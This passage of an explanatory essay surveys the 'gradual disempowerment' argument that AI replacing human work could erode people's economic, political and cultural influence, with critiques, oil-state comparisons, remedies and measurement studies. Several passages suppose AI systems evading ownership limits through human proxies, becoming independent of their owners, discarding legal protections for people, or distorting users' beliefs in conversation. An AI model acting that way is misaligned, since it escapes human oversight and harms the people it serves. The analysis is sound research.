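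A regulator could also repeat the researchers' experiments on real pricing programs by putting one in a simulated market, having a competitor cut its price, and seeing whether the program responds with a temporary price war. Legislators would then have to decide how much of this behaviour to allow, since human shopkeepers also match each other's prices, which is legal if they do it independently.

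Competition law would be even less useful against the production web. Renters could claim money from the landlords because they had arguably been overcharged. But the companies in Critch's scenario sell their goods very cheaply, so their customers would have no overcharge to claim for, even as the companies bought up the farmland.

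## The argument that people lose influence gradually

The customers of Critch's automated companies could not sue for overcharging, because they would not be overcharged, but they could still vote for a government that promised to control the companies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the power of the vote would weaken too. They extend the reasoning behind the production web from the economy to states and culture. They think people could lose influence over all three without any AI system trying to seize power, simply because AI became better than people at nearly every job.

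Proponents of this argument call people's loss of influence over resources and outcomes disempowerment. It is gradual compared with a sudden takeover, but it might take only a few years. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, cites an estimate of five to ten years and thinks the point of no return could come sooner.

### Six claims

The argument runs as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
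2. People keep them that way deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because institutions need human labour and thought.
3. If AI does the work instead, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. A loss of influence in one area causes losses in the others.
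6. Together, these losses could leave people unable to affect what happens, or even to feed themselves.

The argument rests mostly on the idea that institutions treat people well because they need them. A government that wants to fire on protesters needs soldiers who will do it, and a manager who wants to falsify the accounts needs a willing bookkeeper. A government also needs people to work and pay taxes, so it has a reason to educate them and keep them healthy. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, told Rob Wiblin in an interview recorded in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed". He thinks democracy spread because countries with free, educated citizens had stronger economies and armies.

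People's influence as consumers and voters also depends on their work. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP and that workers receive about 60% of national income. Households therefore decide what most of the economy produces, largely with money they have earned. If wages disappeared and nothing replaced them, people would lose their influence as customers along with their jobs. Votes matter partly because a government that ignored an election result would face strikes, unpaid taxes and disobedient officials.

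Pensioners are a possible counterexample to this argument. Few of them work, yet governments in rich democracies pay them pensions and try to win their votes. But they live among workers who have parents to support and expect to grow old themselves, so their treatment doesn't show how a state would treat a population in which hardly anyone worked.

How well institutions serve people now is also debatable. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public opinion with US government decisions on 1,779 policy questions between 1981 and 2002. They found that the majority generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. If they are right, Americans' work gave them less say over policy than the argument suggests, though it may still have protected them from much worse treatment.

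### Four pressures on firms

Kulveit and colleagues identify four reasons for firms to replace people:

- Competitors that use AI can produce more cheaply and decide faster, as in Critch's story. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly predicts that replacing human managers will seem inevitable.
- A firm can copy an AI system as soon as it has enough computing power, but training a person takes years.
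- Human labour comes with minimum wages, payroll taxes and safety rules, and AI mostly doesn't. Andon Labs guarantees its shop staff their pay, for example, but has no such duty to Luna.
- People who expect AI to take over will stop investing in human skills. A student won't spend ten years training for a job that may last only five, so employers later find fewer qualified people and turn to AI sooner.

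The fear of wasted training could affect firms before AI is good enough to do the work. The other pressures depend on how well AI does the work, which varies widely between jobs. Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, but Andon Labs' shop and café were still losing money in September 2026. For now, competition pushes firms to automate programming far more than management.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

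Disempowerment is relative if only people's share of influence shrinks. It is absolute if they can no longer meet their needs.

If AI raised an economy's annual output from 100 units to 1,000 while people's share of spending fell from 100% to 20%, people could buy 200 units, twice as much as before. But they would direct only a fifth of the economy. Automated organisations would direct the other 800 units, which might go into data centres, power stations and weapons.

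Most people would probably enjoy this at first. The danger comes when people and machines need the same things. If people originally spent 20 of their 100 units on food and housing, and automated companies bid up the price of land until these cost ten times as much, people would need 200 units to buy them, which is all they now have with a 20% share of spending. If that share then slipped to 15%, they could no longer afford the same food and housing, and their disempowerment would be absolute rather than only relative.

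Duvenaud expects events to happen in roughly this order, with a long comfortable period before land or energy becomes scarce. He admits that he cannot conclusively explain why people would fail to keep even a small share of the wealth. The tenfold price rise is also a pessimistic assumption, since AI might find ways to grow more food on less land.

### How losses spread between the economy, the state and culture

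A country could pass laws to try to protect people's jobs and incomes. Kulveit and colleagues expect the companies that profit from replacing people to spend some of that profit on changing laws and public opinion, which would then bring them more profit.

For example, a parliament might debate a law that requires a person to be in charge of hiring and dismissals. Automated companies pay most of the country's taxes, so the finance ministry warns that they could move abroad. The companies also fund a campaign against the law. Many voters get their news from AI systems, and some consider one a close friend, so they find the law insulting. After the law fails, companies replace more managers with AI systems and pay a larger share of the taxes, which makes the next such law even less likely to pass.

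It is less obvious how culture could come to harm the people who live in it. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an Alignment Forum critique, is sceptical of much of the paper but accepts one explanation. Until now, beliefs that stopped people from being productive tended to die out, because the groups that held them did badly. If machines did the work, such beliefs could survive.

Another objection in the critique is that people with money would still choose what to watch and read, and would probably copy those who were visibly thriving. This is reasonable, but people's tastes come partly from the culture around them, so whoever produces most of that culture can influence what they choose.

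The same links could also keep people's influence stable, because voters who have money and reliable information can elect governments that protect both. For the argument to hold, something must start the decline, and the loss of wages is the most plausible candidate.

### Comparing AI revenue with oil revenue

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about states in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). In 2022 the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, got only 11.5% of its revenue from taxes on companies. Such a state gains when its people earn more, so it has a reason to build schools and keep order. Drago and Laine expect a state that relies on taxes from AI companies to lose that reason, as many oil states have. The "resource curse" is economists' term for the tendency of resource-rich countries to do worse than others.

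The starkest example given is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where about 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024 despite mineral deposits worth an estimated $24 trillion. But the country has also suffered decades of conflict, so its poverty can't show the effect of resource revenue alone.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea make a better comparison. Between 1995 and 2014, each earned slightly over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and each had one autocrat in power throughout. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine cite, find that autocrats share more of their resource income when they face a credible threat of revolt.

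Norway did much better than either. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil, and its oil fund holds over $300,000 for each citizen. It was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research showing that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. The economic version of the curse also looks weak. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse*, writes that experience in the US, Australia, Chile and Norway does not support the claim that growing oil and gas production must crowd out manufacturing.

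Existing democracies therefore have better prospects than the word "curse" suggests. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and army, so its example does not show what happens when a state no longer needs its citizens' work. Oman's example is even less reassuring, because a ruler with automated police would have less reason to fear a revolt.

Qatar comes closer to a test, because foreigners do most of the work there while citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government. That looks a lot like relative disempowerment. Qatar also counts against the idea that people are safe because others need them, since it depends heavily on its foreign workers and treats them much worse than its citizens.

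AI revenue may differ from oil revenue. An oilfield belongs to whoever controls the ground, but rival developers can build similar models and undercut each other. If competition pushed prices down to cost, customers would keep most of the gain, and AI companies would have little profit for a state to tax. Drago and Laine, however, expect only a few companies and countries to control AI, because it needs so much capital. They also point out that AI, unlike oil, will not run out, so a government has less reason to prepare for life without it.

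### Whether human owners would lose control too

The Alignment Forum critique argues that someone must receive the income that workers lose. If AI systems earn no wages, all of it goes to the owners of capital, who are human and could have their AI invest it for them. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. The critique therefore predicts extreme concentration of power among people rather than the disempowerment of everyone. Its guess is that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

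Concentration alone would be bad for most people. In the invented economy, the poorer nine-tenths of the population might originally have spent 70 of the 100 units, mostly from wages. If wages vanished and this group received only a tenth of the 200 units going to people, it would have 20. The average amount per person would double, but the poorer nine-tenths would have less than a third of what they had before.

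The owners should also notice if their AI systems were harming them. Only a few governments and companies lead in AI. According to the critique, if their leaders had truthful AI advisers, they would see the danger coming and could agree to avoid it. They would also have time to act, because the change is gradual. The usual reply, from Critch, is that a chief executive who notices the harm gains little by stopping unless competitors stop too. This reply is convincing when thousands of companies are involved, but less so when a handful of leaders deal with each other repeatedly.

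Duvenaud compares human owners to kings, who once had absolute power but became figureheads. However, English kings lost their power through open conflict. Charles I was defeated in a civil war and executed, and his son James II lost his throne to an invasion. This history is closer to the sudden takeovers that Kulveit and colleagues contrast with their own gradual scenario.

Like Critch, Mowshowitz expects competition to push owners to let AI systems run without their direct control, and he thinks the argument should include this as a seventh claim. He expects many people to go further and make their AI systems fully independent. Bayern's memberless company could hold property for such a system.

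According to the critique, competition gives owners no reason to take that last step, because an owner can let an AI earn money unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. This seems right, so AI systems that own themselves would probably spread because people were sympathetic or careless. They might also spread slowly. If they held 0.1% of all capital, and their capital grew by 10% a year while everyone else's grew by 7%, they would need about 250 years to own half. If their growth advantage were much larger, they would be a more urgent problem.

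### An AI representative for each person

Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing AI representatives for individual people. Each would know one person's interests and could bargain or argue on that person's behalf at the speed of other AI systems. Kulveit has since argued that these representatives would help but would not be enough, because companies and states would have them too and could pay for stronger ones.

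Big organisations can already afford better lawyers, but even the best lawyers have human limits, and an opponent can sometimes outsmart them. AI would let the richer side buy far more thinking. If a landlord charges 10,000 tenants a disputed $2,000 fee each, winning is worth up to $20 million to the landlord but only $2,000 to each tenant. The landlord could therefore justify spending thousands of times as much on AI for the case as any one tenant could.

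The tenants' representatives could find each other and share the cost, which would be much easier than for 10,000 busy people. Kulveit expects a company's AI systems to cooperate better still, because they share one goal while each tenant wants something slightly different. Extra thinking also has limits, since it can't change what the lease says. Kulveit's research group tried to measure how much a stronger AI gains when AI systems negotiate with each other, but it cut the work back to almost nothing for lack of money.

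Kulveit concludes that people would still need something like a state committed to preserving their power. Duvenaud doubts that states would cooperate. He expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves and deny citizens any AI that could organise an effective protest.

### Whether a peaceful loss of influence would be bad

Matthew Barnett, commenting on the forum post in which Kulveit (2025) announced the paper, argued that a peaceful loss of human influence could be good. The aristocracy lost relative power in the Industrial Revolution, but individual aristocrats did not necessarily become worse off, and most other people gained. Barnett thinks AI systems could gain influence in the same way, through lawful trade, and that their interests may matter morally too. People would live off their property, as many retired people do.

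Duvenaud draws the opposite lesson from the same history. The English aristocracy started with the land and the political connections and could see what was happening. Even so, as he understands it, aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer.

Barnett's argument also depends on AI systems continuing to respect human property. He points out that the law already protects each person from everyone else, who together could easily overpower them. One reply was that chimpanzees could not have protected their habitat by making a law against people. Human laws work partly because most people are similarly strong and benefit from the same protection. Even if AI systems kept the courts for their own dealings, they could drop the parts that protect people.

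People can give up decisions without losing control. According to the Alignment Forum critique, well-aligned AI could be less selfish and more competent than human leaders, and refusing to hand over to it might be a grave mistake. A patient who follows a good surgeon's advice still gets what they want. Unlike someone who has been disempowered, the patient can refuse the operation or choose another surgeon.

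Duvenaud answers the moral question by saying that people alive today should decide what happens to the future. If they came to think that AI systems deserved most of it, they could choose to hand it over. He thinks it would be strange if the best possible future required people to lose control by accident.

### Remedies

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to limit AI's influence. Governments could tax revenue from AI at progressive rates and give the money to people, require human oversight of important decisions, and restrict what AI systems may own. People could also develop social norms against AI that is too independent.

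In the invented economy, a tax of 37.5% on the 800 units that automated organisations spend would give people another 300, raising their share to half of all spending. This would work only as long as the state wanted to collect the tax and hand over the money, and could stop companies from moving abroad.

Mowshowitz doubts that human oversight would help if the overseers couldn't understand the decisions and knew that their employers would replace them for slowing things down. The EU's Platform Work Directive partly addresses this problem by protecting reviewers from dismissal, but that protection doesn't help them understand the decisions. Mowshowitz also expects AI systems to get around limits on ownership by finding people willing to hold property for them.

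Other proposals would strengthen people directly through faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI output that people can understand, and better tools for forecasting and negotiation. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. They call for research into how to keep both individual AI systems and whole societies of people and AI systems aligned with human interests.

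### Attempts to measure human influence

Kulveit and colleagues want to track AI's share of economic activity and its part in major decisions, with similar measures for culture and the state. The public website *Tracking AI Influence* collects such indicators, and Duvenaud mentions a planned Gradual Disempowerment Index. But *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't separate uses of AI that give people more power from uses that take it away. For example, a programmer who has AI write all her code may be able to do more of what she wants. The post suggests adding interviews and other studies of how people use AI in each field.

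The largest measurement so far covers individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million conversations between users and Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

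Users rated these risky conversations more favourably than average. That gives less reason to hope that people will notice when AI is bad for them, although a quick rating may not reflect what someone thinks a month later. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, and Sharma and colleagues could not establish why. These findings don't measure people's influence over institutions, since someone can get excellent advice from AI while the economy stops needing their work.

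In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a measure for institutions based on how many people are in each group of participants just large enough to settle a decision. On a board of five that decides by majority, any three directors can settle a matter, so there are ten such groups. If AI systems replaced two directors, every group would still include a person. If they replaced a third director, one group would consist entirely of AI systems, which could outvote the two remaining people.

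The measure shows that replacing the third director matters more than replacing the first two. Moon and Boudreaux also warn that AI can gain power by shaping which options reach the people who decide. Someone using the measure would need to study how an institution sets its agenda, because a board of five people who see only proposals an AI has selected would look entirely human.

### What remains untested

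The strength of the pressures is still a matter of judgement, and estimates of the danger vary widely. Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a future in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, but treats it as a tail risk, an unlikely but severe outcome. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

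*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose their influence. AI has progressed very fast so far, but mass unemployment could provoke a political backlash that slows its development. Voters would have the best chance of slowing it early, while companies and the state still needed their work.

Nobody has shown that the loss would be permanent either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it, and it notes that depending on AI does not necessarily lead to this. The claim of permanence is easier to test than the others. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if they had to. For example, a company could hand pricing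 back to its staff for a week each year to see whether they can still do it.
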